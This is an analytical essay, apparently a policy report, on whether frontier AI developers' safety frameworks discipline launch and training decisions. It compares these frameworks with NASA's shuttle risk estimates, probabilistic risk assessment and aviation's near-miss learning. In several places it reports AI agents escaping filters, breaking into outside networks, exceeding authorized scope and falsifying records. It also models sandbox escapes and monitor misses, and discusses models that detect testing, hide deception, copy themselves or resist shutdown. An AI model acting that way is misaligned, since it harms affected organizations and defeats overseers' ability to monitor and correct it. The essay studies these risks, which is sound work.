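Two independent assessments show how much of the full practice companies have put in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies for SaferAI, a group that rates AI risk management, on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 100% means exemplary practice, so even a good framework should lose points.

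Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision among the 12 for each criterion would score 51%. The scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, used evidence up to June 3. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including frameworks. No company scored above C+ overall. The table compares the institute's grades for frameworks with SaferAI's scores for the five companies both groups covered.

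| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, risk analysis | SaferAI, governance | Future of Life Institute, frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 11% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% | D |

The other four companies in the institute's index are Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. They have no published framework and received a D− or an F.

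In SaferAI's ratings, nine of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they make go/no-go decisions, but none reached 25% for defining how much risk they will accept. Companies have mostly adopted a procedure for making these decisions, but not a standard for what risk is acceptable. Both sides can cite these scores, because the argument for partial adoption depends only on the procedure, while Khlaaf and West object to the missing standard.

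SaferAI scored what the documents promise, not what companies do, and a company could earn points for a threshold set too high to catch anything. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which it ranked third. Differences of a few points mean little, because the institute's experts chose their own weights within each area and the two groups disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind has the better framework. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5% on a broader set of practices.

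The graders do agree that the frameworks lack specifics. In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* wrote that companies lacked measurable thresholds and clearly defined triggers for safeguards. Seven months later, the next edition found that thresholds were still rarely quantitative and that the frameworks had "weak teeth".

### Tests, records and departures

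The premise about testing has good support. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timelines for when and how often to test a model among the features that published policies share. A developer bound by such a timeline is less free to skip a test whose result it fears.

But a list of tests also determines what a company won't look for. All 12 companies scored 10% or less for committing to search for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. Anthropic's policy never made cyberattacks a formal category, and version 3.0 dropped its references to them in February 2026. Within months, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser.

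Companies also record their judgments. SaferAI gave Anthropic and OpenAI 75% each for reporting risks to senior management and the board. But outsiders mostly see the records a company chooses to publish. If a company makes ten close decisions and publishes only the three in which it chose caution, its public record will look disciplined whatever happened in the other seven. System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, reduce this problem for public launches, but a company can more easily keep quiet about a model that only its staff use. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify company claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

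The best example of a visible departure comes from xAI. In July 2025, it released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. Its draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. Stelling and colleagues could show this only because xAI had written its commitments down, which supports the premise that written commitments make departures visible. Yet Grok 4 stayed on the market, so in this case visibility alone didn't discipline xAI's decision.

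Most departures are harder to spot than that. The frameworks often qualify the most important actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and nobody can show that a company failed to consider something. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for improving a company's own risk management than for helping outsiders hold it to account. That would support the premise about records more than the premise about visible departures.

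### Anthropic's review of its own policy

When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety policy in February 2026, it published an assessment of what the earlier versions had achieved. Anthropic had hoped that the policy would compel its own staff to treat safeguards as launch requirements, and that rivals would copy it. It had also hoped that models reaching a threshold would convince other companies and governments that the danger was real, and that governments would be ready to help by the time the protections became too demanding for one company.

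Anthropic reported success on the first two. Its ASL-3 standard sets safeguards for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic developed increasingly accurate classifiers to block dangerous exchanges, and it put the standard into effect in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. Eleven other companies have since published similar frameworks, by Williams and Freund's count, and some have adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons.

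The other two hopes mostly failed. Governments moved slowly, and the thresholds were much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

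This is a company's account of its own policy, published on the day it weakened that policy, so the company had reasons both to praise the old version and to justify the change. An older piece of evidence is more persuasive because it predates that change. According to the Carnegie Endowment essay, Anthropic was already saying by September 2024 that its security and safety teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3, although none of its models needed ASL-3 at that point. The company was spending money because of a rule about models it hadn't built yet, which is the planning effect Karnofsky had described.

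The influence on rivals is harder to count as a success. If Anthropic's policy led other companies to raise their standards, weakening it could lead them to relax those standards, and one reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thinks the weakening has already "undermined safety frameworks across the board". However, Version 3.0 promises that if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost.

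### Who benefits when a threshold is vague

A rule with ambiguous thresholds can still be useful, depending largely on what the company has to do when it can't tell whether a model has crossed one.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required caution when a model's capabilities were uncertain. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company had to apply the stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one. Claude Opus 4 met the second condition, so the safeguards applied even though Anthropic never established that the model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3.

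Given the same evidence, a rule that required safeguards only after proof of danger would have had the opposite effect. So the fourth premise is true of only some imprecise rules. The number that critics want for every threshold would be valuable, but until those numbers exist, a rule about who has to prove what can provide some of the same discipline.

Such a rule also depends on the company leaving the threshold in place. In February 2026, there was similar doubt about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic decided that it had not, but published the sabotage report that a crossing would have required, so caution again had some effect. Later that month, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the threshold. Williams and Freund explain that the new one is the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic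 also no longer commits to writing the "affirmative case" that went with the old threshold.

Leaving open whether a model has reached a safety threshold can also suit a company. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused Anthropic of changing an earlier commitment around the launch of Opus 4. In the discussion, a reader asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one treated as if it had, and whether the distinction meant that Anthropic had technically kept its word. A company that applies safeguards "as a precaution" gets credit for care without conceding that it has built something dangerous, so it doesn't trigger any promise that depends on that concession.

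### The decisions one by one

The table lists the main launch and training decisions that supporters of the frameworks could cite, and two others that help test their explanation.

| Decision | What the framework required | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards, unless Anthropic could show that the model was far enough below the threshold | Anthropic launched it with the safeguards | Fear of misuse and bad publicity |
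| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Adequate safeguards before releasing a model rated High | OpenAI rated it High in cybersecurity as a precaution and launched it | Fear of misuse; the launch went ahead anyway |
| Claude Mythos, first half of 2026 | Nothing specific, since cyberattacks were not a formal category | Anthropic kept it from general release | Anthropic's own judgment of the danger |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Nothing | The US Commerce Department ordered it suspended | The government order |
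| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Adequate safeguards during development and before release, if rated Critical | OpenAI paused some internal work, rated it Critical and limited its cyber abilities | The Hugging Face incident; fear of a government order |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Safeguards during development for a Critical model | OpenAI paused training twice | Incidents involving its agents |
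| Anthropic's training pause, August 2026 | Nothing specific | Anthropic paused riskier training for several weeks | Incidents involving its models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Adequate safeguards, if rated High or Critical | OpenAI shelved the planned October release | An unreliable product; public scrutiny |

The release of Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case of a rule affecting a decision. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hadn't needed these safeguards, but that the company expected later models might, so it began preparing early. The safeguards took effect the day Opus 4 went on sale. Anthropic might have built some classifiers without a policy, because no company wants to be linked to a biological attack, but it is less likely that it would have had all of them ready on that date.

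According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. As Anthropic did with Opus 4, OpenAI applied a threshold from its framework without proof that the model had crossed it. The classification affected the conditions of the launch but didn't prevent it, so the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would give up to keep its rule.

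**Mythos and Fable 5.** Anthropic's most conspicuous act of restraint in early 2026 was holding back a model because of an ability that its policy didn't cover. People at the company could evidently recognize a dangerous model and hold it back without a predefined threshold. This weakens the inference, in the other cases too, that the company was careful because of its framework. Years of working under a policy may have trained staff to think this way, but the decision can't be credited to the policy's text.

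Anthropic released Fable 5, the version with added safeguards, to the public. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days, under an export-control directive that cited national security. It also reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. By the summer, every American developer knew that the federal government might intervene if it released a model too good at hacking. Even a company with no safety framework would have had a strong reason to limit such a model.

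OpenAI set its framework's Critical threshold in April 2025, well before anyone could know which model would reach it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the threshold, and paused any internal work on it that didn't meet stronger controls, according to Reuters. The pause closely matches the framework, which calls for safeguards during development only at the Critical rating. OpenAI's launch announcement in September says that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

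The timing makes it hard to tell whether the framework led OpenAI to restrict Astra. OpenAI had learned on July 20 that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and after that it would probably have tightened its controls on a more capable model even without a framework. It also began to rate Astra within weeks of the government's action against Fable 5 and Sol, which could also explain the decision. OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time. The restrictions did not keep Astra off the market for long, since the rollout began two days after OpenAI announced the Critical rating.

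*Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Part of this may have come from the rule on developing Critical models. OpenAI's September pause is harder to connect with any threshold, because press accounts attribute it to an incident, though they disagree about which one. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had bypassed a network filter on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot, after which OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

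Anthropic's pause is the most useful comparison with OpenAI's. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. On August 31, it wrote that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Six months earlier, it had deleted its promise to pause. A company can therefore pause without a written promise, and OpenAI's pauses may not have depended on one.

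Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This was probably the most expensive decision in the table, although OpenAI has given no figure. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for three abilities, and this fault isn't one of them. The framework may still have contributed to the decision. If the new model was as capable at hacking as the earlier Astra model, OpenAI would have needed adequate safeguards before releasing it, and these are harder to demonstrate when a model ignores its limits. The model would also have been a poor product, because customers don't want an agent that enters someone else's network without permission. Few companies would have launched one two months after the Hugging Face disclosures.

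### The price at which a rule stops working

A simple model accounts for most of these cases. Suppose a company would spend up to $20 million on a safeguard because it cares about the danger or fears a scandal, and that breaking its published rule would cost it another $50 million in lost trust, departing staff and legal trouble. If the safeguard costs less than $20 million, the company adopts it with or without the rule. If it costs more than $70 million, the company breaks or rewrites the rule. The rule changes the decision only when the safeguard costs between $20 million and $70 million.

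The figures are invented, but the pattern resembles Anthropic's history. The company adopted classifiers, which it could afford, but gave up its promise to pause, when pausing might have meant losing its place in the industry. It also moved security against the most capable state attackers out of its own commitments, after the research organization RAND had judged the highest level of such security "currently not possible". In the model, rewriting is also attractive because a company that changes its rule in advance and explains why may pay much less than $50 million, so the rule affects fewer decisions.

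A vague rule also lowers the penalty for breaking it, since people argue about whether the company did. A law such as California's should raise the penalty, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

The rule can also make bad launches more likely. A company that launches a risky AI model without a framework has to defend the launch on its merits. With a framework, it can answer that the model scored below the threshold and that the responsible committee approved it. That answer may satisfy journalists, customers or a judge even if the threshold was too high. In the model's terms, following the rule reduces the penalty for a bad launch. Critics saw the same effect in the Nimrod safety case. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute suspects AI companies of "safety-washing" when they present their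 products as safer than rivals' although the differences in the largest risks are marginal.

Nobody has measured how often a framework merely makes a launch easier to defend. This would be hard to measure because, in public, such a launch looks the same as one approved under the framework.

### Telling discipline from decoration

A decision would be good evidence of discipline if the company had set the threshold before it knew which model would cross it, the threshold required the decision, the company gave up something substantial as a result, and it would otherwise have decided differently.

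Opus 4 does well on the first two conditions and fairly well on the last, given the hiring that started long before the launch, but poorly on cost, by Anthropic's own description. Astra also meets the first two conditions, and the interrupted training and the restrictions on its cyber abilities presumably cost OpenAI more than the ASL-3 safeguards cost Anthropic. But nobody outside OpenAI can say what the company would have done in August if its agents had not broken into Hugging Face in July. GPT-6.1 Astra has a large cost with no clear threshold behind it, which is nearly the reverse of Opus 4.

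The defense of partial adoption is correct about safeguards that a company can adopt without giving up much. Classifiers that make it harder to get help with a biological weapon protect people whether or not the company would still follow the policy behind them if doing so required a larger sacrifice. The published cases provide much less evidence that a framework would stop a launch that a company badly wanted.

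Internal records could change this assessment in either direction. If California's lawsuit against OpenAI produces planning documents from the summer, they may show whether managers had intended to release Astra with fewer restrictions before the Critical rating applied. The outside assessors now working at OpenAI and Anthropic could look for similar evidence. The most informative case would be a model that crosses a published threshold when a rival is about to launch and there is no recent incident or threat of a government order. None of the decisions in the table came under those conditions.

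## Whether the practices can mature in time

The other main reply to the critics is that aerospace also used the words before it had the substance, which it acquired through decades of work. An AI safety framework that wouldn't stop a model launch today might likewise be able to stop one in ten years. NASA's estimates of the probability of losing a space shuttle are a good test of this reply, because the agency later calculated what the estimates should have been.

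### NASA's numbers

Early in the Apollo program, NASA hired General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely, and General Electric put it at "less than 5 percent". According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), the head of NASA feared that publishing such numbers would do irreparable harm, and ended the work. NASA's guide to risk assessment says the agency then avoided quantitative risk analysis for about two decades.

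The guide also fairly calls the early results "suspect". Apollo crews landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and the other crew came home safely. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of a record that good would have been about one in ten million. NASA gave up the method instead of investigating what was wrong with the calculation.

Engineers relied on failure modes and effects analysis instead. They went through a design part by part, asked what would happen if each part failed in the worst way, and marked as Criticality 1 any failure that could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle. The analysis showed NASA how a design could fail without estimating how likely each failure was. Because managers had no use for probabilities, they didn't collect the data needed to calculate them, such as how long each shuttle component had been running.

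The safety ambitions for the space shuttle were far ahead of the evidence. In 1969, a NASA task group wrote that the shuttle should ideally be as safe for its passengers as a commercial jet.

NASA had to estimate the probability of a launch failure before it could launch Galileo, a Jupiter probe powered by plutonium. The first contractor found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically once in every 34 to 59 launches. The committee overseeing the contract judged that the shuttle's boosters were more reliable and assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. In 1985, NASA's Johnson Space Center put the chance of a fracture in a booster's case or joints, the kind of failure that soon destroyed Challenger, at 1 in 100,000.

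After the Challenger accident, Feynman found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer still told Congress that 1 in 1,000 was probably a little pessimistic. He presented a goal as an estimate, saying the real risk would be 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective".

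NASA then returned to probabilistic methods. Most of the figures below come from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett. The estimates cover somewhat different parts of a flight, so small differences between them mean little.

| Estimate | Chance of losing the shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| First Galileo study, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
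| Second Galileo study, 1983 | About 1 in 35 |
| NASA managers, 1986 | 1 in 100,000 |
| NASA engineers, 1986 | About 1 in 100 |
| New Galileo study, 1988 | 1 in 78 |
| First in-house assessment, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| Unpublished assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full assessments after Columbia, 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| First flight (1981), calculated in hindsight | 1 in 12 |

The last row comes from Hamlin (2011). *Shuttle Risk Progression* used the final risk model and 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at important points in the shuttle's history. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of flying 24 times without a loss, as NASA did before Challenger, is about 12%, so the record that reassured NASA's managers was mostly good luck.

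Hindsight may exaggerate this a little, since the people who built the final model knew how both shuttles had been lost. But even averaged over the whole program, the loss rate was about 1 in 68 flights (two in 135).

The history supports the reply in part. NASA did go from a design goal presented as an estimate to figures that roughly matched its record, and by Hamlin's calculation it cut the risk almost tenfold. But the risk fell in steps, mainly after Challenger and Columbia, and the estimates didn't improve steadily. The 1998 figure, five years before Columbia, was more optimistic than the 1995 one. The most accurate early estimate, from 1983, was based mainly on how often other rockets had blown up. An AI developer might likewise learn more from a count of past incidents than from a sophisticated model with convenient assumptions.

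### How a probabilistic assessment works

Probabilistic risk assessment is a method for working out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Boyer, 2017) gives the example of a leak of hydrazine, a toxic rocket fuel, aboard a spacecraft. The analyst draws an event tree, which branches on whether the spacecraft detects the leak, whether it shuts the leak off and whether the fuel reaches electronics it needs to fly. Each path ends in safety, the loss of some science or the loss of the spacecraft.

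A second diagram, a fault tree, then breaks down each branch. The leak goes undetected if, for example, the controller fails or both pressure sensors fail. The sensors may fail separately or from a shared cause, and NASA starts with the beta-factor model to allow for shared causes. Multiplying the probabilities along the branches gives the probability of each ending.

The nuclear industry took up probabilistic assessment in the 1970s with the Reactor Safety Study. According to Boyer, the study went unused until the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when people realized that it gave insights into the accident that were hard to get any other way. All commercial nuclear plants in the United States now use the method.

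The same method applies to a hypothetical AI company whose agents try to break out of a test ten times a year. The sandbox fails one time in five, the monitor misses one escape in ten, and staff respond too slowly to one alert in four. That makes two escapes a year. The monitor misses 0.2 of them, and staff respond too slowly to a quarter of the other 1.8, or 0.45. The company should expect 0.65 harmful escapes a year, or about two every three years.

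These numbers are invented, and a real company's guesses might not be much better. But the tree still shows which fix would help more. Halving the monitor's misses lowers the total to 0.575, while halving the slow responses lowers it to 0.425. Halving the slow responses would still help more if the agents tried to escape 50 times a year instead of ten. This also fits OpenAI's experience in June 2026, when the alert came but the test continued. NASA's risk manager told IEEE Spectrum in 1989 that the method's real value was in understanding a system's weak points, and a company can get much of that value before it has good data.

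### A margin for what nobody has thought of

An event tree contains only the failures its author has thought of. Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure these omissions by comparing a system's early record with the risk a good analyst would have calculated at the time.

Just before Challenger, the true risk of a shuttle flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found. That ratio was about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which were built under extreme time pressure, and about 3 for the American Atlas rocket. It was close to 1 for Delta, which engineers developed from an older rocket after early failures had exposed most of its faults. Nuclear reactors have melted down 4 to 10 times as often as the Reactor Safety Study predicted. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, also found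 that new rockets at first fail far more often than assessments predict, because the assessments usually describe a mature vehicle.

Benjamin and colleagues attribute the gap partly to haste, complexity and new technology, all of which are present in frontier AI. Taking the worst of these factors, a developer that calculated a risk of 1 in 1,000 should perhaps treat it as 1 in 100. Developers might object that each model resembles the one before, as Delta resembled its predecessor. That's a reasonable point about old faults that stay fixed, but a new model may also have abilities the old one lacked, and the old one's record provides little evidence about those.

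NASA sets a safety threshold for the first flights, which is the highest total risk it will tolerate from known and unknown causes. It sets a stricter safety goal for later flights, once flying has exposed the hidden faults. An AI regulator could do the same, but the approach only makes sense if some early failures are tolerable, and people who worry about very capable AI doubt that they are.

### Learning from crashes

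Aviation's rules came largely from accident investigations. In January 1954, a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. Engineers modified the fleet to address several suspected causes, and it returned to service. A second Comet broke up about two weeks later. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and pressurized it repeatedly to simulate flights until it tore open. The cause was metal fatigue, which a strength test with a single heavy load doesn't reveal.

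The wrong first guess led to 21 deaths. The industry could recover because investigators had wreckage, a spare aircraft and time, and airlines could keep the remaining Comets grounded during the investigation.

Under international rules, aviation accident investigators look for causes to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, they work for an agency separate from the FAA, so they can criticize the regulator too.

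The first serious failure of a very capable AI might be impossible to correct. The AI might copy itself beyond its developer's reach and resist attempts to shut it down, or help someone release a pathogen that nobody can contain. No one could stop the harm the way regulators ground a fleet of aircraft, and there might be no chance to build an improved version. The launch vehicles studied by Benjamin and colleagues typically took about 40 flights to halve their risk of failure, and a developer with only one chance can't reduce risk through repeated attempts.

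Engineers have occasionally faced a hazard like this. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion couldn't ignite the atmosphere. They could trust the answer because they understood the relevant physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a new AI model will do.

The objection depends on the disputed premise that an AI failure could go from minor to irreversible with little in between. The Hugging Face break-in was a serious failure that could be corrected. But OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack to its own agents, and a more capable system could do much more in that time.

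### Can near misses teach enough?

If AI developers can't risk a disaster like Challenger, perhaps they can learn from earlier warning signs, such as the eroded O-rings found after previous shuttle flights. Aviation has also learned from near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United crew had nearly made the same fatal mistake at the same place six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told the other airlines. The FAA and NASA responded by creating a confidential reporting system in 1976. NASA runs it so that pilots can report their mistakes to someone other than their regulator.

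AI companies already have plenty of material to learn from, including the 44 incidents that METR documented. They also have some advantages over airlines. A developer can keep a complete log of what an agent did and rerun the same model from the same point a thousand times. Agents can also go through the equivalent of 40 flights in minutes.

Whether this is enough depends on four assumptions.

1. **Small failures have the same causes as large ones.** This is plausible for a badly isolated sandbox. It is much less plausible for a model that behaves well until it can't be stopped, because such a model would produce no near misses of the relevant kind.
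2. **Someone notices them.** Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records, and models can increasingly tell when they are being tested.
3. **The company acts on them.** The shuttle program's record here is discouraging. According to Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, booster seals had leaked or eroded on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger. He also lists nine flights with damage to the heat shield before Columbia. The most severe case of tile damage came in 1988, more than 14 years before the heat shield failed on Columbia.
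4. **The lesson still applies to the next model.** A fix for one model's way of escaping may not stop a more capable one.

Companies can do most about the third assumption. Johnson found that NASA's safety funding fluctuated with accidents and periods of success, which suggests that organizations invest least in safety when they most need to interpret warnings. In 2004, NASA gave safety staff their own technical authority, which improved how dissenters could appeal a decision. OpenAI also made its largest changes only after the break-in.

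Developers could probably learn enough from near misses about containment, monitoring and misuse. Near misses would help much less with a model that deliberately hides what it would do. Developers would need to detect the deception before it causes any incident, and nobody has shown that current tests can do this reliably.

### Is aerospace the right model?

All of this assumes that AI should try to become more like aerospace. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, doubts that it should, and safety cases are his main example. Safety engineering mostly deals with systems of very many parts that engineers understand and can test, and the hard part is managing the complexity. An AI system is more likely to be a simple arrangement of a few components that nobody understands. A person, or the AI itself, may also be trying to defeat the safeguards. Some research, mostly in computer security,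 adapts safety cases to adversaries, but he considers it too experimental to rely on.

The existence of attackers is a stronger objection to borrowing from aerospace than sloppy use of its terms. A factor of safety assumes that nobody is directing the load at the weakest part of the bridge. Common-cause calculations have the same problem, since an attacker can search for the one input that defeats every layer.

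Critics of his view replied that developers can't make a convincing safety case because they don't know enough yet, and that alignment research exists to fill that gap. On this view, the contrast with aviation is useful because it shows how much more risk AI companies accept than people accept elsewhere. Another person replied that by controlling a fairly powerful but poorly understood model closely and running many experiments, developers could perhaps argue that its risk is as low as 1% to 5%, but called such a risk horrifying. Shlegeris conceded that a safety case needn't treat the AI as an adversary if researchers can first show that it isn't one.

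His point seems right about methods but less so about standards. Research on insider threats, which come from an organization's own staff, may well be a better source of techniques for controlling AI agents. But an organization that uses those techniques still has to decide how much risk to accept and show that it has kept the risk within that limit.

David Manheim, a policy researcher, draws the opposite lesson from engineering, arguing that testing can't show a language model to be safe because nobody has specified what would count as unsafe. Manufacturers rate a metal rod for a certain load, temperature and length of time, so a tester can find that it fails.

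Several readers thought this went too far. They argued that a rod is just as strong if nobody has written a standard for it. There is no standard for grizzly bears either, but people know a fair amount about when it is safe to be near one. If skilled testers try hard to make a model do something dangerous and fail, that is some evidence that this is hard to do. Manheim accepted that a thing may be safe or unsafe regardless of what anyone knows about it. He settled on the narrower claim that a company can't meaningfully call a system safe in some respect unless it can say what being unsafe in that respect would mean.

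By that narrower test, the frameworks do fairly well. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber ability describes one way a model could be dangerous, and the company can make a meaningful claim about that danger. That claim doesn't justify calling the model "safe" without qualification.

A third criticism is that defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering is too narrow. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The engineering definition would exclude philosophical work on what goals an AI should have, theoretical arguments about why AI systems might seek power, and proposals for licensing, because none of these use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object to limiting the field to catastrophes, since bias and loss of privacy are harms too.

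This argument is about the boundaries of a field, so it doesn't show that engineering methods fail when developers use them. But it is a reason not to treat a well-engineered framework as the whole of safety, because a company could fully back every term in its framework and still miss the harms it never listed.

### Attempts to supply the backing

Some researchers have started to build what the critics say is missing. In 2025, Simon Mylius applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method used in aerospace and other industries, to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside a company. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of a system, including its people, and asks whether harm could follow if a control action came too late, at the wrong time or not at all. Mylius found causes of harm that a less structured search might miss. The method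 suits AI better than a parts list does because the analyst doesn't need to know how the model works internally. A staff member's failure to pause a test after an alert, for example, would count as a missing control action.

SaferAI, the group that rated the companies' frameworks, has worked on estimating the probabilities. In late 2025, its researchers published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated these quantities from an AI model's scores on hacking benchmarks. The researchers then combined the estimates and their uncertainties in simulations.

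SaferAI's method is close to the one the nuclear industry developed, and it relates capability scores to harm, which the frameworks mostly don't do. Its weakness is that the inputs are largely expert judgment. NASA's managers also used judgment to arrive at 1 in 100,000, but SaferAI's researchers write down each assumption so that others can dispute it and replace it when data arrive. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly, and a benchmark score may not predict success against a real target, just as biology exam results turned out to be an unreliable guide to performance in the laboratory.

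Adoption is limited. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to model each systemic risk but lets them give the estimate in words. Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Anthropic's policy sets a tolerable probability of harm, so there would be nothing to compare even a good estimate with.

### Two calendars

NASA's first in-house assessment of the shuttle came nine years after Challenger and covered only three of the orbiter's systems plus the engines and boosters. The full version came after Columbia, 17 years after Challenger. By comparison, OpenAI went from its first High rating in cybersecurity at launch to its first Critical one in seven months. The models in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues were out of date before the results appeared.

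AI developers don't have to repeat NASA's delays. NASA spent much of that time refusing to use a method that already existed, which AI developers can copy today. They can also collect data far faster. Other parts are harder to speed up, such as agreeing on a tolerable level of harm, building trust between competing companies, and finding out whether predictions about rare events were right.

The time available also depends on what the companies and governments decide. If the practices need five years to mature and the models will be dangerous in two, the field's youth is a reason for slowing their development rather than for launching them on the current evidence.

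Outsiders could look for several signs that the practices are maturing:

- A company publishes a predicted rate of incidents before a launch, and the actual rate afterwards. Even a bad prediction would be progress, because NASA's estimates became useful only when people could compare them with the record.
- Separate teams estimate the same risk and get similar answers. At NASA in 1986, engineers and managers differed by a factor of 1,000.
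- The estimate includes an explicit allowance for unknown causes, and the company explains its size.
- One company's near miss leads its competitors to change their safeguards within weeks.
- An outside hazard analysis finds a new route to harm, and the launch waits while the company deals with it.
- A company publishes a number that embarrasses it and keeps using the method. NASA failed this test in the 1960s.
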